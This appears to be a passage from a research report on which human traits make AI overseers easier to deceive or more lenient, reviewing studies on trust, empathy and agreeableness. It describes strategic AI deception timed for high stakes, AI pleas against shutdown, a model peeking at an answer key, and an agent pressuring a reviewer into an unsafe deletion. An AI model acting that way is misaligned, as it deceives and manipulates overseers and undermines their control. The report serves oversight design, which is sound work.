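The result did not hold up. Levine, Markowitz and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered test of the same idea in *A Registered Conceptual Replication and Extension of Carter and Weber (2010)*. According to FORRT's *Not Pollyannas*, an entry in a database of replications, trust predicted neither accuracy at detecting lies nor a general readiness to believe. The team expected no effect, and Timothy Levine has a rival theory to defend, but preregistration limits how much this could have shaped the result. FORRT's *Catching the liar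 as a matter of justice* records that a similar claim, that belief in a just world affects how well people detect lies, also failed in two later studies with 528 people in total.

In *Individual Differences Predicting Impression Management Detection in Job Interviews*, Roulin (2016) found with 250 people that trust alone did not predict who could spot applicants faking. Trusting people with high cognitive ability did better, and those with low cognitive ability did worst. If this is right, trust could help some overseers and harm others, but effects that depend on a combination of traits often fail to replicate.

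Trust might still make people more inclined to believe, even if it doesn't change their sensitivity. Bertram, Lalot and colleagues tested this in three studies with 679 people (*Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?*). Participants first answered questions about trust and later judged whether ambiguous statements were true. In the second study the statements supposedly came from other participants, and in the third from witnesses in court.

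Trusting people expected fewer lies in everyday life, but they were no more likely to judge a statement true. In the first two studies, each extra point on a seven-point scale of willingness to trust changed the odds of believing a statement by at most about 6% in either direction. Bertram and colleagues cite the 2024 replication as showing that trusting people do believe more, but the summary in the FORRT database contradicts this. Bertram and colleagues' own studies suggest that any such effect on statements like these is small. However, the statements contained no deliberate signs of deceit, so the studies did not measure gullibility.

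### Believing by default

Levine's truth-default theory helps to explain why dispositional trust matters so little. It holds that nearly everyone believes what they hear unless something makes them think of deception. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021) gives the example of psychology experiments, where researchers often have an assistant pose as another participant. Real participants almost never detect this lie, and presumably trusting and suspicious people both miss it.

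People do a little better when asked to look for lies. Carter and Weber cite a large analysis of earlier experiments, in which people correctly identified 47% of lies and 61% of truths. That is a d′ of about 0.2, which is very low. Suspicion mostly changes response bias. It raises the share of lies people catch but lowers the share of truths they recognise, and Levine reports that the gains and losses roughly cancel out.

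Two experiments in *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* (Stel, Schwarz and colleagues, 2020) offer weak evidence that a distrustful overseer would be worse at detecting lies. People watched videos of liars and truth-tellers while either squinting, which was supposed to make them distrustful, or opening their eyes wide. In both experiments, those who squinted rated the truth-tellers as more deceitful than the liars. The researchers attribute this partly to false beliefs about how liars behave, such as the idea that they avoid eye contact. Levine doubts this explanation because such cues are unrelated to lying, so relying on them should give results near chance. The effects are also implausibly large compared with hundreds of earlier results.

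If truth-default theory is right, how trusting or suspicious an overseer is by nature matters less than whether the task brings deception to mind. A tester looking for lies is constantly reminded of deception, but even a naturally suspicious reviewer may not think of it when approving an agent's commands mainly to keep a project moving.

The default is also sensible in most of life. Levine argues that trust is the better policy unless deception is common or very harmful. Street, another psychologist who studies lie detection, disputes that people fall back on a default. He thinks that when they can't tell from the speaker whether a statement is true, they make an informed guess from what they know about the situation. Under either theory, someone who has heard only true statements from a source will tend to believe the next one.

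### Questionnaires about gullibility

Gullibility should predict who gets deceived better than trust does, because a gullible person misses or ignores the warning signs. *I should have known better* (Teunisse, Case and colleagues, 2020) introduced a 12-statement questionnaire to measure gullibility. Some statements are about how easily the person is persuaded, and the rest are about failing to notice signs that someone is untrustworthy. Scores were unrelated to trust, which supports the distinction between the two. More gullible people scored lower on social intelligence, the ability to read other people's motives and intentions, but not on general cognitive ability.

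Scam victims scored higher on the questionnaire than members of a sceptics' society. This is weak evidence that the questionnaire can predict anything, because one statement reads "If anyone is likely to fall for a scam, it's me", and people who have already been scammed have good reason to agree. In another study by Teunisse and colleagues, participants with higher scores found scam emails more persuasive and said they were more likely to respond.

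That result is more useful, but participants only said what they would do. They also judged only scams, so people with high scores might have found honest emails more persuasive too. Teunisse (2022), in *The Gullible Person*, also tested the questionnaire with a game in which players decided whether to cooperate with a partner who might cheat. She varied the signs that the partner was untrustworthy, and gullibility scores did not predict players' decisions.

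The underlying problem may be asking people about their own gullibility. Markowitz (2024), in *Self and other-perceived deception detection abilities are highly correlated*, found that people's opinions of their ability to detect lies were unrelated to how well they did. An overseer may therefore be gullible without knowing it.

### The 501st answer

Suppose an evaluator has checked 500 answers from one AI system, found them all correct, and now reads the 501st less closely. The evaluator has come to trust this particular system, but may still be suspicious by nature and is not ignoring any sign of deceit. Whether that trust is justified depends on what could make the next answer wrong.

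If the system only makes mistakes at random, 500 correct answers in a row are strong evidence that it is reliable. A system with a 1% error rate would have less than a 1% chance of doing this, and the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 0.6%. If a close check takes ten minutes and a missed mistake takes an hour to repair, skipping the check adds at most about 20 seconds of repair time on average, so the evaluator is right to spend the ten minutes on something else.

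But a system could also be strategic, answering correctly until a wrong answer would win it something important. By Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief,

odds that it is strategic after the record = odds before × (chance of the record if strategic ÷ chance of the record if reliable and honest).

An honest system and a strategic one would both almost certainly answer 500 ordinary questions correctly, so correct answers leave the odds between them about the same. An evaluator who began with a 1% suspicion that the system was strategic should end up slightly more suspicious, because the answers rule out careless systems but not strategic ones.

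Suppose the 501st answer decides whether a change to a bank's payment software is safe, and a deception there would lose 10,000 hours of work. If a strategic system would use this opportunity, a 1% chance that the system is strategic means an expected loss of 100 hours. A ten-minute check that caught only one deception in a hundred would still be worthwhile, because it would save an expected hour. An evaluator who relaxes because the first 500 answers were correct is right that the system rarely makes mistakes, but wrong to infer from this that its motives are good.

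The record may also be worse than it looks, because the check that the 500 answers passed may be poor at catching deception. If 1% of a system's answers were deceptive and the evaluator caught a fifth of those, the evaluator would still have a 37% chance of finding nothing wrong in 500 answers. An evaluator who gradually relaxed the checks has even less evidence, because the later answers passed easier ones.

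A good record is better evidence about a system's motives if it includes occasions when the system could have gained by deceiving and had reason to think nobody would notice. Evaluators can try to create such occasions, but this is getting harder as models become better at telling tests from real use. Until evaluators can do so reliably, overseers should decide how closely to check a system by how much harm a deception could do, and should relax their checks after a long good record only where the stakes are no higher than they were during that record.

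### Reading people and reading AI text

Even if trusting people were better at catching human liars, that might not help them oversee an AI. The more trusting viewers in the job interview experiment said they had paid attention to fidgeting and tone of voice, which are absent from written answers. None of these experiments on trust and lie detection used text written by an AI.

Some cues that researchers have linked to lying also appear in writing, including fewer details and a less plausible story (both listed by Stel and colleagues). Liars may leave out details because inventing them takes effort and makes contradictions more likely. A language model can add details to a false account as easily as to a true one, so a detailed answer is poor evidence of honesty. In the 2026 persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people could barely tell when an AI had made false claims to them.

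In Levine's work on human liars, some people seem honest when they lie, and some awkward people seem dishonest when they tell the truth, so anyone judging by manner misjudges both. Language models often write with the same assurance whether or not they are right. An overseer who takes that assurance as a sign of honesty would make much the same mistake.

The practice that Yamagishi describes also depends on finding out who cheated. A trusting person who lends money to a stranger eventually learns whether the stranger will repay it. An evaluator who approves a deceptive answer may never learn that it was deceptive, so years of experience with AI systems could make evaluators more confident without making them better at detecting deception.

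Checking the content of a statement should transfer better to AI. Levine argues that people detect lies much more accurately when they can compare a statement with facts they know, look for evidence and consider the speaker's motives. An overseer can do some of this with an AI by running its code or reading the log of its actions. This is harder when the AI knows more about the subject than the overseer does, or when it also produced the evidence.

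### Whether trust is a dangerous trait

In the larger studies, dispositional trust made almost no difference to how well people detected lies or how readily they believed ambiguous statements, so it should not be listed among the traits that make overseers easier to deceive. It should not be counted as a protection either, because Carter and Weber's result has failed to replicate.

Gullibility belongs on the list almost by definition, but the existing questionnaire is too weak to identify gullible overseers. Trust in a particular system is probably a greater danger in practice, because anyone can develop it after the system has performed well for a long time. A company that followed the instinct of those 39 business students and hired only suspicious people would still have to deal with that trust.

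## Empathy and compassion

Empathy can change what an overseer does even when the overseer's beliefs about a system are correct, whereas trust changes the beliefs themselves. For example, a tester who has caught a model cheating may still write a gentle report because the model seemed distressed about failing. Training in lie detection would not help in this case, because nobody deceived the tester.

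### Three kinds of empathy

*Lying Because We Care* (Lupoli, Jampol and Oveis, 2017) distinguishes several things that the word "empathy" covers. Cognitive empathy is knowing what another person feels. Emotional sharing is feeling what another person feels, as when panic spreads from one person to the next. Compassion is being moved to relieve another person's distress. One can lead to another. For example, people who imagine the point of view of someone in need tend to feel more compassion. But they can also occur separately, as when a skilled swindler knows exactly what the victim feels and has no wish to relieve it.

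Any of them might make an overseer easier to deceive, so that the overseer sincerely believes a false answer, or more lenient, so that the overseer notices a fault and excuses it. One way to tell these failures apart is to compare overseers' private judgments with their official reports. Deceived overseers are wrong in both, while lenient ones are usually harsher in private.

### Compassion and leniency

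Batson and colleagues (1995), in *Immorality From Empathy-Induced Altruism*, tested whether empathy can make people break a rule they accept as fair. In one experiment, participants learned about Sheri Summers, a seriously ill child on a charity's waiting list, and could move her ahead of other children. About a third of participants moved her up when asked to stay objective, compared with nearly three quarters when asked to imagine how she felt.

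The supervisors who favoured one worker out of empathy agreed with everyone else that this was less fair and less moral. They remembered the rule and still accepted it, so reminding an overseer of the rules may not be enough.

Later attempts to change behaviour by inducing empathy had mixed results. In *Empathy promotes altruistic behavior in economic interactions* (2016), people who had seen a recipient suffering gave away over 70% of their money. In another experiment, 474 people divided €10 with a stranger. Taking the stranger's perspective made them feel more empathy but did not change how they split the money, although the experiment was large enough to detect an effect of typical size. Visible suffering may explain the difference. Neither experiment repeated Batson's test, in which helping one person meant pushing others back.

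Lupoli and colleagues studied a task closer to an evaluator's work. They asked 396 American undergraduates to score a poor application essay by a student at another university, whom they knew only by initials. The students first scored it privately. They then read a short message from the writer, which described a cousin's death two days earlier for half of them and a trip to buy groceries for the rest. Finally, they scored the essay again, knowing that the writer would see the result. The researchers told the students that feedback would help the writer improve the essay and perhaps win a prize, so honesty was also a way to be kind.

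| Message from the writer | Private score (0–100) | Score shown to the writer | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cousin's death | 24.9 | 30.3 | 5.4 |
| Buying groceries | 27.0 | 29.1 | 2.1 |

Both groups inflated their scores, but the group that read about the death inflated them by 3.3 points more (0.37 standard deviations). A randomly chosen student from that group would have inflated more than a randomly chosen student from the other group about 60% of the time. This modest effect would rarely rescue very bad work, but it could decide a borderline case.

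An auditor who saw only the final scores would have missed the effect almost entirely, because the group that read about the death happened to start lower. The researchers could detect it only because they had each student's earlier verdict. A company could do the same with little effort by having evaluators record a score before they talk to the system, then checking who changes it and in which direction.

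The students who had read about the death said they cared more about sparing the writer's feelings, but not that they cared less about being honest. An evaluator's sincere commitment to honesty is therefore poor evidence that compassion has not affected the scores. These students also rated the writer as more competent and trustworthy, though a bereavement is not evidence of either. These higher ratings did not explain the inflated scores, but a similar effect could matter in oversight, because overseers who come to see a system as trustworthy may check it less closely.

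In a second study, Lupoli and colleagues measured how compassionate 139 online workers were in general and found that more compassionate people inflated their feedback more. The correlation was 0.18, though the true value could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.34. The most compassionate participants raised their scores by 6.0 points and the least compassionate by 4.2, so even the least compassionate were lenient. Evaluators' scores probably depend more on what they have just read about the system they are judging than on how compassionate they are by nature.

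Compassion can also change an overseer's private verdict. *Empathic concern for violators modulates victims' evaluation of third-party punishment outcomes* describes an experiment in which 27 people judged an unfair 90–10 division of money. When they felt concern for the person responsible, their average fairness rating rose from 1.2 to 2.2, and their outrage fell from 6.3 to 4.9. The study is small, but if it is right, comparing private and official verdicts will miss some leniency, because compassion makes the fault seem less serious to the overseer even in private.

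Some evidence suggests that empathy does not always make people more lenient. In *When the killing has been done* (2020), more empathic people did not choose milder punishments for people who had killed someone in a moral dilemma. They judged the killings less acceptable than other participants did, presumably because they also felt for the victims.

This balance may be harder to strike when judging an AI. The people a dangerous model might harm are usually unknown and in the future, while the model is present in the conversation. Lupoli and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people feel more compassion for one identifiable victim than for many victims described by statistics. An overseer could therefore feel compassion mostly for the model, even if they would care just as much about its victims if they met them.

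### Whether empathic people are easier to deceive

*Will Get Fooled Again* (Baker, Ten Brinke and Porter, 2013) tested whether people who read emotions well catch more liars. The 116 participants watched 20 videos from several countries, each showing someone pleading for the safe return of a missing relative. Half of the people pleading were responsible for the disappearance or murder. Participants judged whether each plea was honest, said how confident they were, and rated their own emotional response.

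Total emotional intelligence, a broad measure of how well people understand and handle emotions, did not predict how well participants told honest pleas from deceptive ones. Participants who scored higher on one component, the ability to perceive and express emotion, tended to be worse at telling them apart (lower sensitivity, d′). People with higher emotional intelligence were also more overconfident and felt more sympathy for the liars.

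The result for d′ could be due to chance. It concerns one component of a scale whose total score was unrelated to telling honest pleas from deceptive ones, and testing four independent components with no real effects would produce at least one significant result about 19% of the time. The study also could not show that sympathy caused the mistakes, because people who had already decided that a plea was honest would naturally feel sorry for the person making it.

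Stewart, Wright and Atherton (2019) ran a similar test with 115 people and real, high-stakes footage, and found the opposite. People who were better at perceiving emotion or had more cognitive empathy were better at detecting deception. The two studies are about the same size, so they don't settle whether skill at reading emotions makes people easier or harder to deceive. The overconfidence finding may be more useful, since it fits other evidence that people do not know how good they are at detecting lies.

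There is also little reason to think that cognitive empathy makes people lenient. *The effect of conversation on altruism* (2024) reviews earlier research in which cognitive empathy did not reliably predict how much people gave in a money-sharing game. People prone to emotional sharing gave more in that game, but in another study they gave less to charity. In the essay experiment, compassion explained the inflated scores, but feeling upset oneself did not. Compassion is the only one of the three kinds of empathy with reasonable evidence of a drawback, and that drawback is leniency.

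Cognitive empathy can mislead an overseer when the other party is an AI. People learn to read feelings from other people, whose words have some regular connection to what they feel. A language model can write about fear because it learned from human writing about fear, so even an overseer who reads people well may draw confident conclusions from words that mean something else, or nothing. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson et al., 2026) cites research comparing models' self-reports with measurements of their internal states. The two matched in some models but only weakly in Gemma 3, a Google model.

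### Robots that object to being switched off

The students in the essay experiment believed they were reading about a real person's grief. Overseers know they are dealing with a machine, and that knowledge might protect them. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested how much it protects people in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*

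In one experiment, 85 people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. Each participant planned a week with it and answered its questions about things like pizza and pasta. An experimenter secretly controlled what it said. A voice on a loudspeaker then told the participant that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half the participants, the robot then begged them not to and said it was scared.

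Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the robot object to being switched off left it on, compared with one of the 42 who heard no objection. Of these 14 people, eight said they had felt sorry for the robot and six said they had not wanted to act against its will. Some gave more than one reason. Those who switched the robot off took an average of 10.0 seconds to try when it had objected and 4.7 seconds when it had not.

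The researchers also varied how sociable the robot was. It joked and talked about itself with some participants and kept to the task with others. People liked the sociable robot more and felt more stress afterwards, but they were no more likely to leave it on. Among those who heard the objection, people who had met the businesslike robot hesitated for 14.4 seconds, compared with 6.2 for those who had met the sociable one. The researchers suggest that the emotional outburst surprised people because the businesslike robot had shown no emotion before. A system without a friendly manner can still win concessions by appearing distressed.

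The 30% share of participants who gave in is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 45%. The share would probably be lower at work, because leaving the robot on had no downside for the participants and nobody had told them to switch it off. Instructions seem to make a large difference. Horstmann and colleagues describe a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in which participants had to give a robot increasingly strong electric shocks. The participants showed compassion for the robot and were visibly uncomfortable, but all of them went up to the maximum voltage. In another experiment, everyone obeyed an instruction to smash a small robot with a hammer.

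Compassion for machines therefore seems to affect behaviour mainly when people have discretion. A reviewer with a written rule for when to stop an agent has less room for pity than one told to use their judgement. The obedience experiments are a poor model for oversight, though, since they also show people doing something they feel is wrong because an authority told them to.

Text alone can arouse compassion, which matters because most overseers deal with text rather than with a robot that has a face and a voice. In the essay experiment, the paragraph about the cousin's death raised students' average compassion from 1.5 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, though it came from a stranger they never saw. The other party doesn't have to resemble an adult human either, and seeming dependent may matter more than similarity. The National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009)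 describes an experiment in which undergraduate women felt more tenderness for a child, a dog or a puppy in need than for a fellow student.

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

The best-known case of an evaluator moved by an AI is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was checking whether LaMDA, a language model the company was developing, produced hateful or discriminatory language. During long conversations, LaMDA described itself as a person and said that it feared being turned off. Lemoine came to believe it was sentient, meaning that it could have feelings and experiences. He told his managers, who looked into the claim and disagreed, and in June 2022 he made it public. Google put him on leave and then fired him (Center for Reducing Suffering, *The AI Welfare Question*). The company said he had broken its confidentiality rules.

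Nobody knows how much of this was due to compassion. Lemoine, who was also a priest, said that his religious beliefs had shaped his view, and he had thought about the question at length rather than reacting out of sudden pity. There is no sign that he graded LaMDA's language too generously. Google said that hundreds of its staff had talked with LaMDA and that it knew of nobody else who had made such claims. If so, the model had almost no effect on the typical evaluator.

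But one evaluator was enough to make Google lose control of the matter. Lemoine talked to a newspaper. He did not have the power to release LaMDA, but someone with the same convictions and more access might have done more.

### When concern for an AI may be right

Treating Lemoine's concern for LaMDA as a weakness assumes that there was nothing to be concerned about. That was very probably true of LaMDA, but it may not be true of every later system. If a later system could suffer, an overseer's hesitation to hurt it would be as reasonable as a vet's hesitation to hurt a dog.

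*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) argues that some AI systems may soon deserve moral consideration and that companies should prepare for this while the question is open. (Anthropic paid for some of the early research, and Long, Sebo and colleagues describe the report as independent.) *AI Welfare Risks* goes further and argues that AI systems could realistically have welfare in the near future under every major theory of welfare. Some theories require conscious experience, while others require only real goals or desires, which an AI might have without feeling anything. *AI Welfare*, a review by the AI ethics research group MINT, mentions forecasts that put the chance of conscious AI at 4.5% or more in 2025 and 50% by 2050. These forecasts are little more than organised guesses, but even a 4.5% chance is too high to ignore when companies run millions of copies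 of a system.

The possibility that an AI system has interests does not mean overseers should judge its behavior leniently. Whether it has interests matters directly only to decisions about how to treat it, such as whether to delete it, retrain it or repeat a distressing test. Having interests has no bearing on whether it cheated on a test. An evaluator who raises a score out of compassion records a false result, even if the system can suffer.

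A plea is also poor evidence that the system making it has interests. A system that suffered might beg not to be shut down, but so might one that felt nothing and had learned from human writing in which people facing death beg for their lives, or one that wanted to escape control. Developers can also train such behaviour away. Jhaveri and colleagues cite work in which a small amount of extra training stopped Gemma from expressing frustration when people kept rejecting its answers. After such training, a system's silence is poor evidence that it has no interests.

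If AI systems have interests, the systems that never complain have them too. An overseer who spares only the system that pleads is favoring it over the others, as Batson's participants favored Sheri Summers when they moved her up the waiting list.

A commenter on *Sympathy for the model or welfare concerns as takeover risk*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that an AI that wanted only what is good for humanity would not ask for consideration for its own sake, so an AI that does ask is not fully aligned. Others in the discussion reply that if people value the welfare of AI systems, an AI that shared their values would value it too. A practical objection is that if overseers treated every complaint as a sign of danger, a system that really was suffering could never report it without being punished. Developers would also have a reason to train systems to keep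 quiet, and would then lose whatever information the complaints contained.

### Whether AI safety and AI welfare conflict

Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims argued in a 2025 paper that keeping AI systems safe is in tension with treating them well. Safety researchers confine models, watch them constantly, deceive them in tests and alter their preferences. Doing these things to a person would usually be wrong, and if models have interests that matter, doing them to models needs a justification too. MINT calls this tension the sharpest idea in the recent literature on AI welfare.

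Deception is probably the hardest case. To find out whether a model would misbehave if it had the chance, testers have to make the chance seem real. Asking the model's permission first would spoil the test. Researchers deceive human volunteers too, but the volunteers agree to take part, can leave, and learn the truth afterwards.

*Understand, align, cooperate* argues that we don't have to choose between safety and welfare, though it accepts that some tensions between them are real. Many of the best measures would help both people and AI systems. For instance, a reliable way to see what a model wants would reveal both danger and distress, and a model that really wanted to do its work would need less confinement. Critics of this last solution object that it may be wrong to create a being whose deepest wish is to serve, a problem MINT calls the "willing servant" and lists among the open questions.

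Jhaveri and colleagues argue that safety researchers should care about a model's apparent welfare, even if the model feels nothing, because apparent welfare can predict misbehaviour. They study what they call functional welfare, meaning behaviour that resembles that of a contented or distressed being and varies with the model's own sense of how well it is doing. When they repeatedly rejected the answers of one version of Gemma, it showed more signs of frustration. It also became more likely to break rules, and its rate of looking at an answer key rose by 38 percentage points. Training the model on its own accounts of solving problems reduced the signs of frustration. These are preliminary results from one model, but they suggest that evaluators should report any signs of distress they notice, and that testing only fresh copies of a model may miss how it behaves after a run of failures.

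They also show that an evaluator can be considerate without being lenient. The evaluator can fail an answer and explain why, instead of rejecting it twenty times without comment.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion proposes putting safety first and making up for any wrongs to the AI later. The commenter compares this to a government that locks up a suspected terrorist, investigates, and compensates the suspect if the suspicion was wrong. The comparison works best when the harm is reversible. A company can run a shut-down model again only if it has kept the weights. Anthropic promised in 2025 to keep the weights of the models it has released for as long as the company exists.

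The argument for postponing AI welfare and compensating AI systems later depends on people keeping that promise. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, records the opinion that people will probably not grant AI systems rights that require sacrifices from people unless people also benefit, given how people have treated other beings. If so, the compensation could easily never come, and the argument for postponing welfare is weaker than it looks.

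An overseer who favours AI interests still has reason not to help a system escape control. According to a comment on *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact*, Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, has argued that an AI takeover could be even worse for the welfare of AI systems. The system that takes over might disregard the others' welfare. So even someone who is sure that a model can suffer cannot conclude that letting it escape would reduce suffering.

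### How an institution can handle welfare claims

Lemoine's managers considered his claim, but he and the public had little reason to trust their conclusion, since agreeing with him would have hurt Google. If a company wants its overseers to leave such questions to others, it has to provide a credible place to refer them. Long and colleagues recommend that companies acknowledge AI welfare as a serious issue, start assessing their systems for it, and prepare policies in advance. Preparing policies matters most for oversight, because an overseer facing an AI's plea should not have to invent one on the spot.

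An overseer who hears a system claim to suffer could record the claim and pass it to a welfare panel, then finish the task by the original criteria. If the overseer feels too affected to do that, a colleague who has not talked with the system can take over. Neither step requires the overseer to decide whether the claim is true or to pretend to feel nothing. The panel should include outsiders, because the company has a financial interest in rejecting claims.

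The panel would need better evidence than the conversation that moved the overseer. Jhaveri and colleagues propose three tests of whether a model really is in a welfare-like state:

- Several different measures should agree, for example what the model writes and what researchers detect inside it.
- The state should predict behaviour outside the situation that produced it.
- If developers have trained a model to change its state, it should still differ from the original model when both continue from the same conversation.

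A model that fails these tests gives the panel good reason to give its plea little weight, but passing them would not prove that the model feels anything, because no behavioural test can yet settle whether a model is conscious. To test for manipulation, a panel could also check whether the model reports distress when it has nothing to gain. If it reports distress only when someone is about to block its release, the panel should suspect that it is trying to influence the decision.

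The panel's powers matter as much as its evidence. It could order remedies that leave human control intact, such as keeping a model's weights, ending a needlessly distressing test or changing how evaluators give feedback. Anything that gives a system more freedom, such as lifting a restriction or cancelling a shutdown, should go through the same approvals as any other safety decision. Otherwise an AI could gain freedom by winning the panel's sympathy instead of the overseer's, and panel members who chose the job because they care about AI welfare might be easier to sway. Having them work only from written records would reduce that risk, but they would then be deciding a being's treatment without hearing from it directly.

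## Helpfulness, politeness and returned favours

People also agree to things they should refuse even when nobody is in distress. They hold a secure door for the person behind them, sign a form because a colleague is waiting, or accept an explanation they didn't follow because asking a third time would be rude. Psychologists class much of this as agreeableness, but a single score for that trait combines several habits that a deceiver could exploit separately.

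### How good manners lead to a wrong approval

Imagine a reviewer who reads an AI agent's request to delete some old records, notices that there is no backup, and correctly thinks the answer should be no. The reviewer might still approve the request for any of these reasons:

- **Wanting to help.** The agent explains that the deletion is the last step in a job a colleague needs today. The reviewer starts thinking about how to get the job finished, and no longer about whether the deletion is safe. Refusing feels like letting someone down, although refusing unsafe requests is what the reviewer is there for.
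- **Avoiding conflict.** A refusal usually has to be defended. The agent answers each objection, and the reviewer has to reply or give in. Approving ends the argument at once, while the damage comes later and may fall on somebody else.
- **Deferring to authority.** The agent mentions that a manager has agreed to the plan, or just seems to know the database better than the reviewer does. The reviewer concludes that someone better placed has already settled the question.
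- **Returning a favour.** The agent spent the morning fixing the reviewer's own code, so a refusal seems ungrateful, though the favour has nothing to do with the missing backup.

Wanting to help, disliking arguments and feeling grateful mostly affect response bias, meaning that the reviewer sees the problem but approves anyway. Deference can also reduce sensitivity, because people who assume that an expert has checked something tend to stop looking. A fixed rule, such as no deletion without a backup, should help in all four cases, because the reviewer only has to check a fact and can blame the rule for the refusal.

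The habits don't always occur together. A blunt manager who enjoys arguments may still feel strongly about returning favours, and a shy one may resent being asked for help but never refuse. Deference and returning favours also depend only partly on agreeableness. So overall agreeableness could easily fail to predict who gives in, even if each habit matters.

### Agreeableness in personality surveys

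In *How neurotic are scam victims, really?*, Modic and Lea (2011) expected agreeable people to respond to scams more often. They surveyed students at the University of Exeter, readers of the technology site Ars Technica and members of a forum for scam victims. Of the 429 people who gave usable answers, 74 had responded to an internet scam in the past three years. Modic and Lea compared these 74 with 75 people chosen at random from those who had not responded to one.

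The survey measured the Big Five, the traits psychologists most often use to describe personality: agreeableness, extraversion, conscientiousness, neuroticism (a tendency to worry and get upset) and openness to new experience. Agreeableness did not predict who had responded. Each extra point on the agreeableness scale went with 16% lower odds of responding, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 53% lower to 47% higher.

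Extraversion did predict responding, with each extra point raising the odds by about 80%. Each extra point on the habit of thinking before acting halved the odds, which agrees with the larger fraud surveys, where impulsivity was the most consistent risk factor. Modic and Lea also report that less open people were more likely to respond, but that result is doubtful. Their table gives openness exactly the same estimate, margin of error and test statistic as self-control, which looks like a copying mistake, and openness had no significant effect in their fuller model.

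The result for agreeableness is harder to interpret because agreeable people in the sample also tended to be extraverted (a correlation of 0.41), and the model controlled for extraversion. If agreeable people get into trouble because they chat with more strangers, that effect would have been counted under extraversion. But it would mostly reflect greater exposure, which matters less for overseers.

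Judges and colleagues surveyed Canadian fraud victims, who did not stand out for agreeableness either. These victims were less conscientious than other people, but conscientiousness made no clear difference in Modic and Lea's sample. Results like these are not a sensible basis for choosing overseers.

Questionnaires may also measure how people like to see themselves. In a phishing study summarised by CybSafe, a security company, employees' helpfulness was related to how they said they would react to imaginary emails. But these answers did not correlate with what they did when the researchers sent them test emails.

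### Asking staff for their keys

Researchers learn more by asking people for something they should refuse to give. In *The persuasion and security awareness experiment*, Bullee, Montoya and colleagues (2015) sent 31 people to the offices of 118 employees at a Dutch university. Each visitor followed a script to ask the employee for the office key. Some employees, chosen at random, had earlier received information about social engineering, the practice of deceiving people into giving away access or information.

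Of the 72 employees who had received no warning, 45 (62.5%) gave a stranger their keys, compared with 17 of the 46 who had been warned (37.0%). With samples this small, the warning could have reduced the share by anywhere from about 8 to 43 percentage points. Bullee's doctoral thesis, whose abstract appears on the website of Fraudehelpdesk, a Dutch fraud advice service, covers 162 people and reports a share of 59% among unwarned employees.

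Employees often handed over their whole bunch of keys, including those to their home and car, according to the University of Twente's *UT researcher attacks colleagues* (2017). They probably did not think about the risk, or found it awkward to refuse someone standing in front of them, rather than weighing the risk and accepting it.

People do not expect to behave like this. In a survey of academic researchers in the Netherlands, described in CREST's *Psychological manipulation*, only 3% said they would give their office key to a stranger. Survey respondents picture the request but not the embarrassment of turning away a polite visitor. An overseer who sincerely promises to refuse improper requests may be just as wrong about what they would do.

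The visits also tested deference. Half the visitors used authority to back up their request, but this made no significant difference. This is surprising because Bullee (2018) found that attackers in social engineering scenarios relied on authority considerably more often than on any other principle of persuasion. A plain request may work so well that authority adds little. But with a sample of 118, the study could reliably detect only an effect of at least about 25 points, as large as the effect of the warning, so authority could still matter a good deal.

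In a separate telephone experiment with 92 employees, Bullee tried to exploit the urge to return a favour. The caller warned employees that their computer was in danger, which was meant to make them feel indebted, and then asked them to install some software. Forty percent of those who hadn't been told about such tricks did so, compared with 17% of those who had. This benefit disappeared when more time passed between the information and the call. Because the figures don't compare calls with and without the favour, they don't show how much the feeling of debt contributed. Fear for the computer would explain the result equally well.

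Workman (2008), in *A test of interventions for security threats from social engineering*, compared employees' questionnaire answers with their observed behaviour. Commitment, trust, obedience to authority and the way people assessed the threat were all strong indicators of whether social engineering succeeded. Obedience is close to what this section calls deference, and commitment is the closest of the four to feeling obliged to return a favour.

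Workman looked at whether people did what a deceiver wanted, whereas the lie detection experiments, in which trusting people were no worse at spotting lies, measured whether people believed a statement. This difference may explain why the results for trust seem to contradict each other. Someone can doubt a caller's story and still go along with the request, and trust may make that more likely without making them worse at spotting lies.

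Workman also found that the best remedy depended on which factor was most prominent. This makes sense if the habits are separate. An employee who defers to managers may need explicit permission to challenge them, but that permission would not help a colleague who feels indebted for a favour.

### Reluctance to challenge authority or ask questions

In 2017 and 2018, researchers working with the FINRA Foundation, an American charity that teaches people about investing, interviewed 17 people who had encountered scams, ten of whom had lost money. In a report on the interviews, also titled *Exposed to Scams*, Honick, DeLiema and colleagues (2021) propose that people lost money more easily if they believed that authority should not be questioned, or that asking questions makes a person look ignorant.

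One interviewee was a 19-year-old student whom the researchers call Jackie. A caller asked for somebody else, and when Jackie gave her own name, he said he was calling for her after all. He claimed to be from the tax authority and told her she owed back taxes and could be arrested. Jackie believed him anyway. A shop cashier sensed something was wrong and asked whether she was all right, but Jackie said she was chatting with a friend. The researchers think she was afraid of the government and embarrassed to show she did not know how the tax system worked.

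Another woman, Lauren, often got similar calls and hung up. She knew that the tax authority does not threaten people with arrest by phone and that nothing has to be paid the same day, because "there's always a process". Lauren was less deferential than Jackie, but she also knew more, so the interviews can't separate the effects of deference and knowledge. Seventeen interviews also can't establish that a belief makes people lose money, especially when the interviewers knew who had lost it.

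Others stated the finding more firmly as they repeated it. FINRA's *New Research Examines Why Some Consumers are More Vulnerable to Financial Scams* (2021) stated that people who held these beliefs were more likely to lose money. Investment Executive then reported the finding under the headline *Agreeable personalties more vulnerable to fraudsters*, although the interviewers had not measured agreeableness.

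The 2025 study by DeLiema and colleagues counts against the idea about authority, since valuing obedience made no difference to losses. Their test of reluctance to ask questions was much weaker. In a pilot survey, they measured people's confidence in their ability to cope, found no link with losses, and dropped the measure from the main survey. But confident people may be more reluctant than unsure people to ask a basic question, so that part of the idea remains open.

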